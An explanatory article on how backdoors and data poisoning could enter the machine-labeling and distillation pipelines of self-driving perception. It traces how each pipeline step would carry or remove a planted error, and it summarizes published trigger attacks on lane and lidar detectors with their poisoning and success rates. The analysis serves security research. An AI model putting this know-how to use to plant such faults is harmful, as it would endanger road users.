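# Poisoning of offboard auto-labeling and pseudo-labeling for driving perception

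## How large offboard models came to label driving data

A self-driving car's perception system identifies nearby objects, such as vehicles and people, and estimates where they are, how large they are and which way they face. Its neural networks learn from sensor recordings paired with labels that describe what each recording contains. For years people wrote nearly all of these labels. Large models in data centers now write many of them, and the smaller models that run in cars learn from them.

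Labeling driving data with a large offboard model saves a great deal of labor. It also gives one model influence over what many others learn, so an attacker who corrupts the labeling model, or the footage it labels, might affect all of them.

### Perception in the car and in the data center

The onboard detector is the real-time model in the car that finds and classifies objects. It has milliseconds to do this, on a computer that must not cost too much or drain the battery, as the robotaxi developer Motional explained in *Technically Speaking* (2021). It can use only present and past sensor data. An offboard model does the same job in a data center after the drive, so it can be large and slow. It can also use data from later in the drive, because the whole drive has been recorded. If a bus hides half of a van, the onboard detector has to estimate the van's length, while the offboard model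 can use later frames in which the bus has moved.

The usual output is a 3D box, defined by seven numbers for an object's center, length, width, height and heading, plus a class such as vehicle or pedestrian. The box covers the whole object, including sides that no sensor has detected. To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the true ones by intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that two boxes share divided by their combined volume, counting the overlap once. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats an IoU of 0.7 as the common standard for vehicles and 0.8 as a strict one. Even at 0.7, a box of exactly the right size and heading fails if it sits about 80 centimeters too far forward on a car 4.5 meters long, or about a third of a meter too far to one side. Average precision (AP), the standard detection score,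 accounts for both missed objects and false detections at the chosen IoU threshold.

### Teachers, students and planted faults

In teacher-student training, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. For driving, people first label a modest amount of footage, the seed set, and engineers train the teacher on it. The teacher then labels a much larger collection, the transfer set, and the student learns from those labels. The transfer set is mostly fleet footage, which a company's test cars or its customers' cars have recorded and uploaded. A label that a model writes is an auto-label. Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, call it a pseudo-label.

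The teacher can pass on a hard label, which is just its final decision, such as a box of class "cyclist". It can also pass on a soft label, which contains the scores behind that decision, such as 70 percent cyclist, 25 percent pedestrian and 5 percent nothing. For detectors, the soft label is often a heatmap, a grid of the road from above with a score in each cell. Distillation means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Each training step measures the gap between the student's output and the teacher's, then adjusts the student to narrow it. Training doesn't check whether the teacher was right, so if the teacher labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, training pushes the student toward the same mistake.

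Teachers often make mistakes of this sort by accident. A teacher trained on few snow scenes will miss cars in snow, and its students will probably miss some of them too, but engineers can find the problem by testing in snow. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a hidden behavior that someone has planted, and it stays dormant until a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a detector might find vans as reliably as any other detector but report empty road whenever a van carries a particular striped panel, which is the trigger. Ordinary test footage contains no such panels, so the detector's AP looks normal. Security researchers therefore separately report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

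The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker alters some of the examples, or causes someone else to mislabel them, and the share of examples affected is the poisoning rate. In the crudest case, a recording shows a van with a striped panel, but the labels have no box for the van. A reviewer who plays the video next to the labels can catch that. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label. For example, the footage might show striped panels on many vans, each with a proper box, so the reviewer has nothing to correct. The detector may still learn to treat the panel itself as evidence of a van, and may later report a van, and cause the car to brake, when it sees a panel propped against a fence. Machine labeling suits this kind of attack because the teacher model supplies the labels, so an attacker who can put objects in front of fleet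 cars never has to touch them.

### Why labeling moved from people to models

Drawing 3D boxes is slow because a labeler has to find each object among scattered points, fit a box whose far side may be out of view, and keep that box steady from frame to frame. The Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of recordings from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), has 1,150 sequences of about 20 seconds at ten frames per second, with 3D labels on every frame. That is about 230,000 labeled frames for less than six and a half hours of driving.

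In 2018 Motional released nuScenes, five hours of driving in which people had annotated 1.4 million objects. Three years later it wrote that five hours from two cities could not teach a car to drive anywhere. Its next dataset, nuPlan, held 1,800 hours from four cities, all labeled automatically. Labeling it by hand at the density of nuScenes would have taken about 500 million annotations.

Tesla also found that manual labeling could not keep up, even with a much larger staff. Karpathy and Elluswamy (2021), then the heads of Tesla's vision and Autopilot software teams, described its efforts in *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a public presentation. Tesla first bought labels from an outside firm, but they were slow to arrive and not very good, so it built an in-house group of more than 1,000 labelers. The labelers first drew outlines on single images. Later they labeled a 3D reconstruction of the scene,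 and software projected each label into every camera view, so that one label served many images. This was much faster but still not enough. Karpathy thought that people are good at judging what a thing is and computers are good at geometry and tracking, so the work should be split that way. Some months earlier, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Labelers Increasingly … On Autopilot* (2021) had reported from an earnings call that Tesla's labelers were increasingly checking machine labels instead of drawing their own.

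Tesla's onboard networks had been losing track of the car ahead when a truck dumped snow that blocked the camera's view. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet, and the labeling system labeled 10,000 of them in a week. Elluswamy said that people would have needed several months. Tesla repeated this for 200 different conditions. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) gives the same general account of the talk, including that the demand for training data had outgrown what human labelers could supply.

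The reason to build a special offboard model is hindsight, since a company could label large volumes of footage with the car's own detector. Elluswamy gave the example of speed. In the car, a network has to estimate another vehicle's velocity from what has happened so far, but a model working on the recording can look at where the vehicle went next and "basically cheat". Motional gave other examples. Later footage can show whether distant lights at night belong to an approaching car or a row of streetlamps. A truck visible only from behind shows its true length once the car overtakes it. A pedestrian who was visible before and after passing a tree must have been behind it in between.

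Training a model on its own guesses predates the use of large offboard models to label driving data. Dong-Hyun Lee proposed pseudo-labeling for image classifiers in 2013. The classifier learns from the labeled images, assigns its most confident category to each unlabeled one, and then trains on those categories as if they were true. Because the same network is both teacher and student, the student has no better-informed model to learn from. Later versions of the procedure achieved the best results of their day on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark.

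In 2021, Qi and colleagues at Waymo extended this approach to 3D driving data with a teacher model that reads the entire recording, including frames after the one being labeled. To compare its labels with human ones, three experienced labelers independently relabeled five sequences. On vehicles, the labelers averaged an AP of 86.5, against 85.4 for the model. Under a stricter overlap threshold, their lead widened to 60.5 against 56.9. The sample was small, but the results made machine labels look like a serious substitute for human ones.

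In the more telling experiment, the student was small enough to run in real time. With human labels on a tenth of the training sequences, it reached an AP of 64.3. Adding the teacher's labels for the other nine-tenths raised this to 70.0, compared with 71.2 when humans labeled everything. In a second test, on footage from a domain that the teacher had not trained on, a student gained about one point by learning from its own labels and nearly five by learning from the offboard teacher's. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the quality of the teacher, which is why a company would rely on it so heavily. However, these scores are averages over ordinary traffic, so a teacher with a backdoor could earn the same ones.

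### What the companies say they do

Company statements differ a lot in age and detail, and several stop short of the thing one would most like to know.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes adapting one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, into three teachers: a Driver that produces driving actions, a Simulator that produces virtual traffic, and a Critic that evaluates driving. The teachers are too large for everyday use, so Waymo distills each into a smaller student, and it designs the onboard student's structure to mirror the foundation model's. The post does not state that these teachers write box labels. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, does mention auto-labeling. It describes a loop in which Waymo extracts difficult cases from its driving, uses "advanced auto-labelers"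 to categorize them, and retrains its models. Given the company's 2021 research, these auto-labelers probably write 3D boxes too, but this is a guess.

According to Waymo's December post, the Critic teachers produce signals for training students and also help build evaluation datasets automatically. This matters for security because a fault in the foundation model that all the teachers come from could in principle affect both the training and the test. Waymo does not discuss that possibility, and it may well have separate tests that would catch the fault.

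Waymo also puts a second system in the car. According to the August post, a separate AI-based validation layer checks every trajectory that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering, did not meet the company's safety bar. The validation layer looks like a strong defense against a student that has learned to steer badly. If the student has instead learned to miss a certain van, the layer should still stop the car if it interprets the lidar independently. But if it takes its object list from the same perception network, the van will be missing from the list and the layer won't check the trajectory against it.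 According to the December post, the foundation model's structured outputs, including objects, make safety validation in the car possible. This suggests that the layer uses at least some of the same perception outputs, but neither post makes clear whether it also detects objects independently.

Tesla has described the labeling of objects in the most detail, though that description dates from the 2021 talk. The process starts with a clip of 45 seconds to a minute, with video and motion data, from one of Tesla's engineering cars or a customer's car. Tesla's servers run large networks over the clip, other algorithms merge the results into one consistent set of labels, and people can then correct any remaining errors. That December, Karpathy posted sample outputs of some new networks. Electrek quoted his comment that they were "too raw to run in the car" and fed the auto-labelers instead, which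 makes them offboard models. In *Tesla's master plan for autonomy*, Jost (2023) reported from an investor event that auto-labeling was using roughly 30 percent of a cluster of 14,000 graphics processors. As an example of the loop, Elluswamy said that Tesla's cars were braking for parked vehicles, so the company pulled 14,000 similar videos from the fleet, added them to the training set and retrained the networks.

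It is unclear how much Tesla still relies on a teacher model that draws boxes to train a student detector. Elluswamy (2025) said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that a single network now takes in video and outputs driving actions, with no explicit step that detects vehicles or road boundaries. The network can still output objects, and Tesla can train it to do so as a side task, but only the driving actions control the car.

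Tesla still uses one model to teach another. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Tesla's statement that it distilled the software of its newer cars into a version for older ones. The teacher itself drives cars, so it is not strictly an offboard model. Tesla has also advertised for people to distill "massive teacher models" into small students for its cars, with soft labels among the methods, though a job advertisement is weak evidence of what the company has shipped. Tesla still recruits people to label images and video from its fleet, according to one of its recruiting pages.

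In November 2021, Motional described choosing training data by running both its onboard and its offboard perception over new recordings and looking for cases where they disagreed. Its practice may have changed since. Because the offboard system was much more accurate, Motional could use its output as the training label. This is sensible when the offboard system's errors are accidental, but it works badly if the system has been corrupted, because the onboard detector's disagreement may be the only warning. If the offboard system erases a van that the onboard detector correctly found, training on that label teaches the onboard detector to miss it. Motional also said that auto-labeling had cut annotation time for new data from weeks to hours, so that it could retrain on a road closure the same day, and that it used the labels for prediction, planning and mapping as well as perception.

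NVIDIA differs in offering its teacher to other developers. Alpamayo 2 Super is an open model with 34 billion parameters that reads video from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA presents it as an offline teacher and auto-labeler and says developers can distill it into compact models for its in-car computer. The license lets them sell the result without further permission. Its auto-labels are short written explanations of driving decisions, which NVIDIA calls Chain-of-Causation traces, with 2D boxes around the relevant objects in the camera images, rather than the 3D boxes used to train lidar detectors. By default the labeler also receives the car's recorded future path, so it too works with hindsight. NVIDIA compared the labels with expert annotations on about 8,000 of its own clips, using another model as the judge, and reported a similarity of 0.652, against 0.450 for a general-purpose open model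 of similar size. The labels are clearly closer to the experts' than the general-purpose model's, but still differ from them. A developer who adopts such a teacher also takes on the risk of any problems in its weights.

None of these company statements gives the share of current training labels that a machine wrote, or the share of those that a person then reviewed. They do show that companies use teachers to pass on driving behavior and written reasoning as well as boxes, and that one teacher can serve many students. The case for doing so depends on the teacher being more accurate than the student on average, and on its mistakes being accidental. That leaves open what students learn when someone has deliberately made the teacher wrong about one kind of object.

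## The steps of a labeling pipeline and what each does to a wrong label

Before an offboard model's raw detections become labels, other software links them over time, corrects their positions and discards some of them. Any of these steps can remove a planted error, leave it unchanged or spread it. Waymo's 3D Auto Labeling, which Qi and colleagues described in 2021, is the best system to follow in detail because they published nearly every setting. They measured its accuracy on ordinary traffic but did not test it with planted errors, so the claims below about such errors are inferred from its design.

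A label can be wrong in four ways. A false box marks an object that isn't there. A missing box leaves a real object unmarked. A label can have the wrong class, such as a pedestrian marked as a vehicle. A shifted box has the right class but the wrong position, size or heading. A step that repairs one of these errors often doesn't repair another.

### Detection from ten angles

The pipeline begins with a large detector, MVF++. For each frame, it takes the current lidar scan and the previous four, aligned to cancel the recording car's movement. It outputs boxes, each with a class and a score from 0 to 1. The score is the product of the detector's confidence in the class and its estimate of how close the prediction lies to the object's center.

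If an attacker has corrupted the teacher, the error first appears at this step. Using several scans does little to prevent it. A striped panel on a parked van appears in all five scans, and an anomaly recorded in only one scan stays in the input for the next four frames.

The next step is test-time augmentation, which runs the same detector on several altered copies of the input and combines the results. The pipeline rotates the scene to ten different angles around the vertical axis, runs the detector on each, and merges the ten sets of boxes using the method from *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019). The method groups overlapping boxes and averages their coordinates, giving more weight to boxes with higher scores. The merged box gets the average score of its group, reduced in proportion to the number of views in which the detector did not produce the box.

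Suppose that one view out of ten produces a false box with a score of 0.9. The merged score is a tenth of that, 0.09, and the tracker discards anything under 0.1. If all ten views produce the box, its score stays at 0.9. Shifts average out in a similar way. If three views place a van a meter too far forward and seven place it correctly, all with equal scores, the merged box is 30 centimeters off. Fusion also protects against missing boxes. If a planted fault hides the van in eight views but the other two find it with a score of 0.9, the merged score is 0.18 and the van stays in. (These sums assume that Waymo kept the method's usual scaling, which Qi and colleagues do not mention.)

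To survive test-time augmentation, a planted fault has to work at nearly every angle. A detector that has learned a trigger probably responds to it at nearly any angle, because MVF++ training rotates each scene by a random angle of up to 45 degrees and vehicles in the seed set already face in every direction. Test-time augmentation added 3.4 points of AP, more than any other detector improvement Waymo tested, by removing errors that appear at only a few angles, but it would not remove a backdoor that works from any angle.

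### Tracking and cropping

The tracker links the merged boxes from every frame into tracks, each with one object's identity number and sequence of boxes. It first discards detections with scores under 0.1 and converts the rest to fixed map coordinates. It then matches boxes between frames by how much they overlap when viewed from above. A Kalman filter predicts each object's next position and blends the prediction with the new detection.

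Blending reduces an error that lasts one frame, because the prediction moves a stray box back toward the object's earlier path, but it doesn't correct an error that repeats. If every box for a parked van is half a meter too far forward, the tracker predicts that the van will stay there, and each new detection matches that prediction. A false box that appears at the same spot in every frame gives the tracker the same data as a real parked car.

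The tracker can also copy an error from one box to later ones. When a detection's heading differs from the track's by more than 90 degrees, the tracker treats the detection as reversed and flips its heading. This fixes an occasional reversed box. But if the first box in the track is reversed, the tracker flips the later, correct headings to match it, and a later step has to correct them.

The pipeline then crops out the lidar points inside each tracked box, plus a margin around it, and every later step works on these crops. A missing box is therefore the hardest error to undo. If the detector finds nothing at the van's position in any frame, the van has no track and no crop, so later steps never process its points, however many there are. Objects can also be lost this way without any poisoning. In a busy intersection that Qi and colleagues examined, the final labels lacked people in unusual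 poses, such as sitting, and objects that were mostly out of view.

The missing labels are more likely to be recovered if the detector finds the van in some frames. The pipeline can put a single box for a parked object into every frame of the recording, although Qi and colleagues do not say whether this includes frames in which the detector missed the object. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) introduced a later offline labeler that keeps every detected object in the labels until it leaves the range of the sensors. This rule is modeled on the habits of human labelers and should repair many omissions, but it should also keep a phantom vehicle in the labels for just as long.

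### One box for a parked car

Before refining the boxes, the pipeline sorts vehicle tracks into static and moving. A simple classifier does this using the variance of the box centers and the distance between the first and last centers, and it is right more than 99 percent of the time. All pedestrians count as moving. Tracks with fewer than seven measurements, or 0.7 seconds of recording, skip sorting and refinement, and their boxes go directly into the final labels. If a false object lasts only half a second, the pipeline therefore never examines it more closely than the detector did.

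For a static vehicle, the pipeline merges the cropped points from every frame. As the recording car drives past a parked van, it scans the rear, then the side, then the front, so the merged points describe the van's shape much better than any single scan. One network separates the van's points from those of the road and neighboring cars. Another fits a box to them, then refits it from the improved position. This produces one box for the whole recording, which the pipeline converts to each frame's coordinates using the recording car's known position.

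So if the van is in view for all 20 seconds, one wrong box becomes 200 labels, all wrong by the same amount in the same direction. A reviewer who plays the recording would notice a box that jumps around, but this one stays still, as a parked van's box should.

For static objects, the pipeline starts refinement from the position of the highest-scoring detection in the track. Waymo compared this with two alternatives by measuring how many refined boxes overlapped the true ones by at least 0.8. The share was 56.9 percent when starting from the highest-scoring detection, 54.0 percent from the average of all detections, and 52.5 percent from a random one. The highest-scoring detection is the best choice on ordinary data, since it usually comes from the best viewpoint. However, it looks like the weakest of the three against a planted error. One wrong box among 200 hardly moves an average, but it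 becomes the starting point if it has the highest score.

The damage from a bad starting box is less certain and may be small. The fit depends on the van's points as well as the starting box, and in training the refinement networks started from randomly chosen detections, good and bad. They should therefore often correct a shifted box, as long as the crop contains most of the van. Refinement is the step that most directly compares a box with the measured shape of the object. The networks also use only the positions of the points and ignore the strength of the reflections, so they could not respond to a trigger that consisted purely of unusual reflectivity. But they learn from the same seed set as the detector, so poisoned labels in that set may have affected both.

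The refinement networks output only a position, a size and a heading, so they can't reject a false box or correct a wrong class. Given the crop from a phantom vehicle, they would fit a box to whatever points it contains. Refinement could also make a misclassified object's label worse, because Waymo trained separate networks for vehicles and pedestrians. The vehicle network estimates size by adjusting one of three templates, the smallest of which is two meters long. A pedestrian misclassified as a vehicle would go through this network and probably be given a vehicle's dimensions.

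A moving object gets a separate box in each frame. The network combines lidar points from five frames with the object's boxes from 101 frames, or about ten seconds. Adding the box sequence to the points raised the share of refined boxes that met the strict overlap standard from 62.0 to 65.8 percent. One wrong box in the sequence should have little effect on the others, but if most are wrong in the same way, the sequence reinforces the error.

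Further measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest that the detector largely determines which objects end up with labels. Vehicle AP rose only from 84.5 to 85.8 when they replaced the tracker with one that linked every detection correctly, and to 85.0 when they instead sorted objects perfectly into static and moving. Refinement added about five points at the usual overlap threshold and more than eight at the strict one, as one would expect of a step that improves the position of existing boxes. Detection also takes nearly all the processing time, about 15 minutes for a 20-second recording on one graphics processor, compared with 28 seconds for everything else.

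The last step is a score filter. For the student's training labels, Waymo used a very permissive threshold, keeping every box that scored above 0.1. Even so, the student came close to one trained entirely on human labels. The teacher had learned from only 79 human-labeled sequences, about 15,000 frames, and then labeled 142,000 more frames. Anyone who corrupted the labels of those 79 sequences would have had some influence over nearly everything the student learned.

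### What changed with STELLAR

The 2021 pipeline is no longer current, though many later labelers have the same outline. The best evidence of current practice is *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, May 2026), which describes a family of Waymo perception models that take lidar, camera and radar data. The largest has 483 million parameters. Waymo trained the models on 50 million examples, each from a different ten-second clip. The full collection covers 169,000 hours of driving and contains 431 billion 3D boxes.

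People drew some of these boxes. Waymo trained an offboard labeler on them and used it to generate the rest. The paper does not give the proportions. Waymo later used 600,000 human-labeled clips for a separate stage of training. If those are all the human-labeled clips it has, people labeled about 1% of the clips, compared with 10% in the 2021 experiment.

The labeler builds on *MoDAR* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which uses motion predictions to carry information between frames. A lidar detector first finds objects in each frame, and a tracker links them. A forecasting model then takes 1.1 seconds of an object's track and predicts its position throughout the next eight seconds. A second model predicts backward, from later frames to earlier ones. For each frame, the predictions become virtual points, each with an estimated position, size, heading, class and confidence. The system adds these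 to the real lidar points and runs a final detector on both. Predictions can come from up to nine seconds before or after the frame. On the Waymo Open Dataset, this raised a strong detector's heading-aware AP from 69.9 to 72.5 with past frames only, and to 76.4 with past and future frames.

This method affects a planted error differently from fitting one box per parked car. A false detection that lasts about a second could produce virtual points over about 16 seconds, eight in each direction. The final detector can reject these points when the lidar shows empty road. But the method is meant to help where lidar returns are few, at long range or behind other vehicles, and false points would be hardest to reject there.

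Missing boxes should become rarer. If a striped panel on one side of a van makes the detector overlook the van, the recording car also passes the front and the rear, where the panel is out of view. Detections from there would supply virtual points for the frames in which the panel is visible, so the van might still get its box. A student would then learn from correctly labeled footage that a van with a striped panel is a van. To keep the van out of the labels, the fault would probably have to work from every direction. How closely Waymo's current labeler follows the 2023 design is not public, though it is known to use several kinds of sensor and both past and future frames.

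STELLAR's training has three stages. The first, pre-training, uses only "positive, high-confidence auto-labels", meaning boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. In my fusion example, the van that only two of the ten views found had a merged score of 0.18. If the scores were comparable, it would pass Waymo's old threshold of 0.1 but fail this one.

The phrase leaves open how pre-training treats the space outside the boxes, which is the most important question for missing boxes. Normally, boxes train a detector to find objects, and the empty space between them trains it to report nothing. If pre-training follows that practice, a missing box trains the student to ignore the van. If Waymo instead excludes unlabeled space from the training signal, the student learns nothing from the missing box and can still learn from the other vans in the data. The STELLAR paper does not specify which approach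 Waymo uses.

Each training example has one randomly chosen frame from a clip plus three earlier ones. Pre-training makes roughly one pass through the data, so an error that the labeler repeated across all 100 frames of a clip would enter training about once. This is better than learning from every frame, but it doesn't help if the same fault affects many clips.

In the second stage, the model makes eight or nine training passes over the 600,000 human-labeled clips. The third stage prepares it for the Waymo Open Dataset benchmark using that dataset's 798 training sequences, which also have human labels. In Waymo's tests, a model with 96 million parameters scored 66.8 when trained on the benchmark alone, 71.5 when first pre-trained on the machine-labeled data, and 75.7 with the human-labeled clips added as well.

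The human-labeled stage should correct many of the labeler's ordinary mistakes, since ordinary footage has many correct labels that contradict them. But if a striped panel triggers a backdoor and none of the 600,000 clips shows such a panel, none of their labels contradicts the backdoor. The backdoor might still fade with further training, but only as a side effect.

Waymo also distilled its best STELLAR model into the smallest one, which has 25 million parameters. The student trained on the same 600,000 clips, for 160,000 steps on the teacher's heatmaps and then for 40,000 steps on human labels. It scored 4.7 percent higher than a model of the same size trained on human labels for all 200,000 steps. This helps an attacker because most of the student's training follows the teacher, even where a person has labeled the scene correctly. But the clips are a small, well-examined set in which a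 trigger may never appear. The paper does not state whether a model trained this way runs in Waymo's cars.

### What a filter can and cannot remove

Nearly every pipeline has a confidence filter, which works best on false boxes, especially accidental ones. A detector that mistakes a dumpster for a car will often give the box a low score, and the filter removes it. A successful backdoor trains the detector to give its false box a high score, so the planted box would usually pass the filter.

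A filter can't restore a missing box, because there is nothing to score, but it can create one by discarding a correct detection with a low score. In experiments on ordinary photographs, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Teacher*, found that a student's training failed with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, probably because so many real objects had lost their boxes. A threshold of 0.3 let in enough false boxes to lower the student's accuracy. Because too strict a filter does so much harm, engineers are under pressure to keep the threshold fairly low, which makes it easier for an attacker to get false boxes through.

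Omissions in machine labels affect what the student detects. *DetZero* (2023) repeated Waymo's 2021 experiment with a newer offboard labeler, using human labels for 79 sequences and machine labels for 719. The machine labels included fewer pedestrians than the human labels, mostly because they omitted difficult, distant ones. The student trained on this mix produced fewer false detections than one trained only on human labels. *DetZero* presents this as a benefit, but a student that has learned not to report doubtful distant pedestrians will presumably also miss some real ones.

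A wrong class passes the filter as easily as a right one if the detector is confident of it. *Rethinking Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines a further problem with rare classes. A 5 percent sample of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, contains 12,343 people and only nine toasters. A teacher trained on so few toasters gives them low scores, and a threshold that suits people discards them. Lowering the threshold for rare classes and giving them more weight in training raised AP on the ten rarest from 23.9 to 26.0. A driving company might sensibly do the same for strollers or wheelchairs, but its filter would then be loosest for the classes with the fewest correct examples to outweigh a planted wrong one.

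A class score can miss shifted boxes because it measures confidence that the object is, for example, a van, and is a weak indicator of whether the box is in the right place. The same researchers therefore added a second score for position. Similarly, the score in Qi and colleagues' detector depends partly on the distance to the object's center. Either measure should catch boxes misplaced by ordinary error. But the same network places the box and computes the score, so a network that an attacker has trained to shift certain boxes could still give them the highest position score.

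People would also find small shifts hard to notice. In Waymo's 2021 study, boxes by experienced human labelers overlapped the official boxes by 81 percent on average, and the auto-labels overlapped them by 80 percent. For a 4.5-meter car, an 81 percent overlap would mean an error of nearly half a meter if the whole difference came from a shift along the car's length. A planted shift of that size would be no larger than the usual disagreement between careful people. A sideways shift of half a meter could decide whether there is room to pass a car parked beside the lane.

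Training the student on heatmaps avoids the filter. The student learns to match the teacher's raw scores, so if the teacher scores a van at 0.2, the student is trained to output 0.2 there. A filter at 0.3 would have labeled that spot as empty road. Raw scores keep some information about objects the teacher is unsure of, but they also keep faint errors that a filter would have removed. In the *Dense Teacher* experiments, replacing filtered boxes with raw scores raised AP only from 31.5 to 32.0. Keeping the scores in the most promising regions and setting the rest to zero raised it to 33.3. STELLAR's student learned from the teacher's raw heatmaps, and the paper mentions no such selection.

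### Labels from vision-language models

All of these pipelines begin with human labels for the company's own driving data. A newer kind instead uses a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text and can find objects from a written description. *VESPA* (Tempfli, Rivera and Lienkamp, 2025) combines several such public models to produce 3D boxes. It first removes lidar points from the ground. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, then searches each camera image for objects that match prompts such as "car" and "pedestrian" and keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. Another model traces each object's outline, and the pipeline collects the lidar points that fall inside it. It keeps the largest connected cluster, fits a box to it, and enlarges the box if it is too small for its class, using typical sizes that a language model supplied.

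This pipeline finds objects only through the camera images. If the image model misses a van, the van's lidar points never become a box, even when the lidar has measured it clearly. A wrong class can also make the box the wrong size, as in Waymo's pipeline, because each class has its own typical dimensions. But the tracker estimates motion only from neighboring frames, and the pipeline does not fit one shared box to a parked car, so an error in one frame should stay mostly in that frame.

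On nuScenes, a standard detector trained on these labels reached an AP of 53.0 with all objects treated as one class. The same detector reached 51.8 with human labels for 5 percent of the training data, 62.0 with 10 percent, and 82.1 with all of it. This is a good result for a method that uses no human labels, but far below what a company with its own labeled data can achieve.

The savings explain the interest. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, estimated that people would need about 2,500 hours, at a cost of $46,000, to draw the 1.3 million 2D boxes in a driving dataset called BDD. A vision-language model labeled the same images in under 20 minutes for 29 cents. They then trained small detectors from scratch on the machine labels from several models, at different confidence thresholds. On BDD, labels from a model called YOLO-World gave these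 results:

| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Share of boxes that were correct | Share of objects labeled | Student's AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 401,485 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.271 |
| 0.5 | 148,782 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.259 |
| 0.8 | 21,053 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.247 |
| Human labels | 1,286,871 | | | 0.434 |

Across all four datasets in the study, the strictest threshold produced the most accurate boxes but the worst-performing student models. Griffin and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold, around 0.2, which improves the students' accuracy but again lets more false boxes through.

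Missing labels hurt the student surprisingly little. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the share of labeled objects from a quarter to less than a fiftieth, yet the student lost less than a tenth of its AP. The remaining examples of cars were apparently enough for it to learn the class. The loss was much greater when a whole class went unlabeled. Some of the labeling models never marked a rider, perhaps because the word is ambiguous, and students trained on YOLO-World's labels scored zero on riders at every threshold. The same detector trained on human labels scored 0.313.

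A corrupted teacher that leaves out vans whenever they carry a striped panel falls between these cases. The omission is consistent, as it was for riders, but the data also contains many correctly labeled vans without the panel. The student could ignore the panel and still detect the vans that carry it, or it could learn to miss them. The outcome depends partly on how the fault got into the teacher and how strongly it affects the teacher's outputs.

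## How the labeling model itself can be poisoned

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a labeling model through the seed set it learns from, the pretrained weights it usually starts from, or the training run itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) groups attacks on driving vision by whether they target the data, the model or the input. An attack on the input deceives a trained model, for example with a printed patch on a car's hood that hides the car from a detector. An attack on the data or the model changes the labeling model itself, so the fault persists in the labels it produces afterward.

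| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled examples in the seed set | A small share of the recordings and their labels, for example as an annotation firm or a data supplier | Sometimes the detector's design or the lidar's wavelength |
| Correctly labeled examples in the seed set | A small share of the recordings, or possibly just objects in the scenes they show | How the training software shrinks images, or enough similar data to train a stand-in detector |
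| Pretrained weights or a ready-made teacher | The model before the developer adopts it | The model's full design and weights, but nothing about the developer's own footage |
| Tampering during training | The training job, as an insider or an outside service | The model and usually the developer's data |

### Wrong labels in the seed set

The simplest route is mislabeling, which requires an attacker who handles the labels. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed a dishonest annotation firm or data vendor, since driving developers often buy annotation. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones near the lane boundary, one upright and one on its side. They edited the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public lane dataset, redrew the lane labels in those images to lead the wrong way, and trained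 four lane detectors of different designs on the result.

Han and colleagues measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane, rather than AP, because a lane is a line and not a class. On ordinary images, the backdoored detectors were off by an average of 0.5 to 2.7 degrees, depending on the design, about the same as clean ones. On images with the cones, they were off by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees. Twenty poisoned images, about 0.6 percent of the set, were nearly as effective as a hundred. The paper reports an overall success rate of about 96 percent with less than 3 percent of the data poisoned, though each test set had only 50 images. The result is relevant to 3D detection because it shows that a backdoor can alter a continuous output, such as a position, as well as a class.

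The same approach can make a lidar detector miss a car. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the attacker supplies labeled recordings to a company that pools data from several sources, and knows the design of the company's detector. The attacker adds the lidar points of a large ball to the roofs of some cars and deletes those cars' boxes from the labels. With 14 percent of the training frames poisoned, the PIXOR detector missed 92 percent of the cars that carried the ball. With 2 percent poisoned, it still missed more than half.

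Zhang and colleagues measured the attack's effect on ordinary frames by the drop in recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, and did not report AP. The attack with a 92 percent success rate lowered recall by seven points. They consider this a small loss, but a company that compares each new model with the last one would probably notice it. A smaller ball succeeded 85 percent of the time and lowered recall by one point, which would be much easier to miss. The attack was weaker against two other detectors, with success rates of 83 percent against PointPillars and 63 percent against VoxelNet. Zhang and colleagues suspect that VoxelNet's data augmentation, which varies the training scenes, made it less sensitive to the ball. Offboard teachers also train with augmentation, so the VoxelNet figure may better predict how well the attack would work on them.

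They also tried the attack on a road. They put a cargo bag on the roof of a sedan and drove a lidar-equipped car toward it, starting 30 meters away and ending 5 meters away. The backdoored detector missed the sedan in 96 percent of 187 frames.

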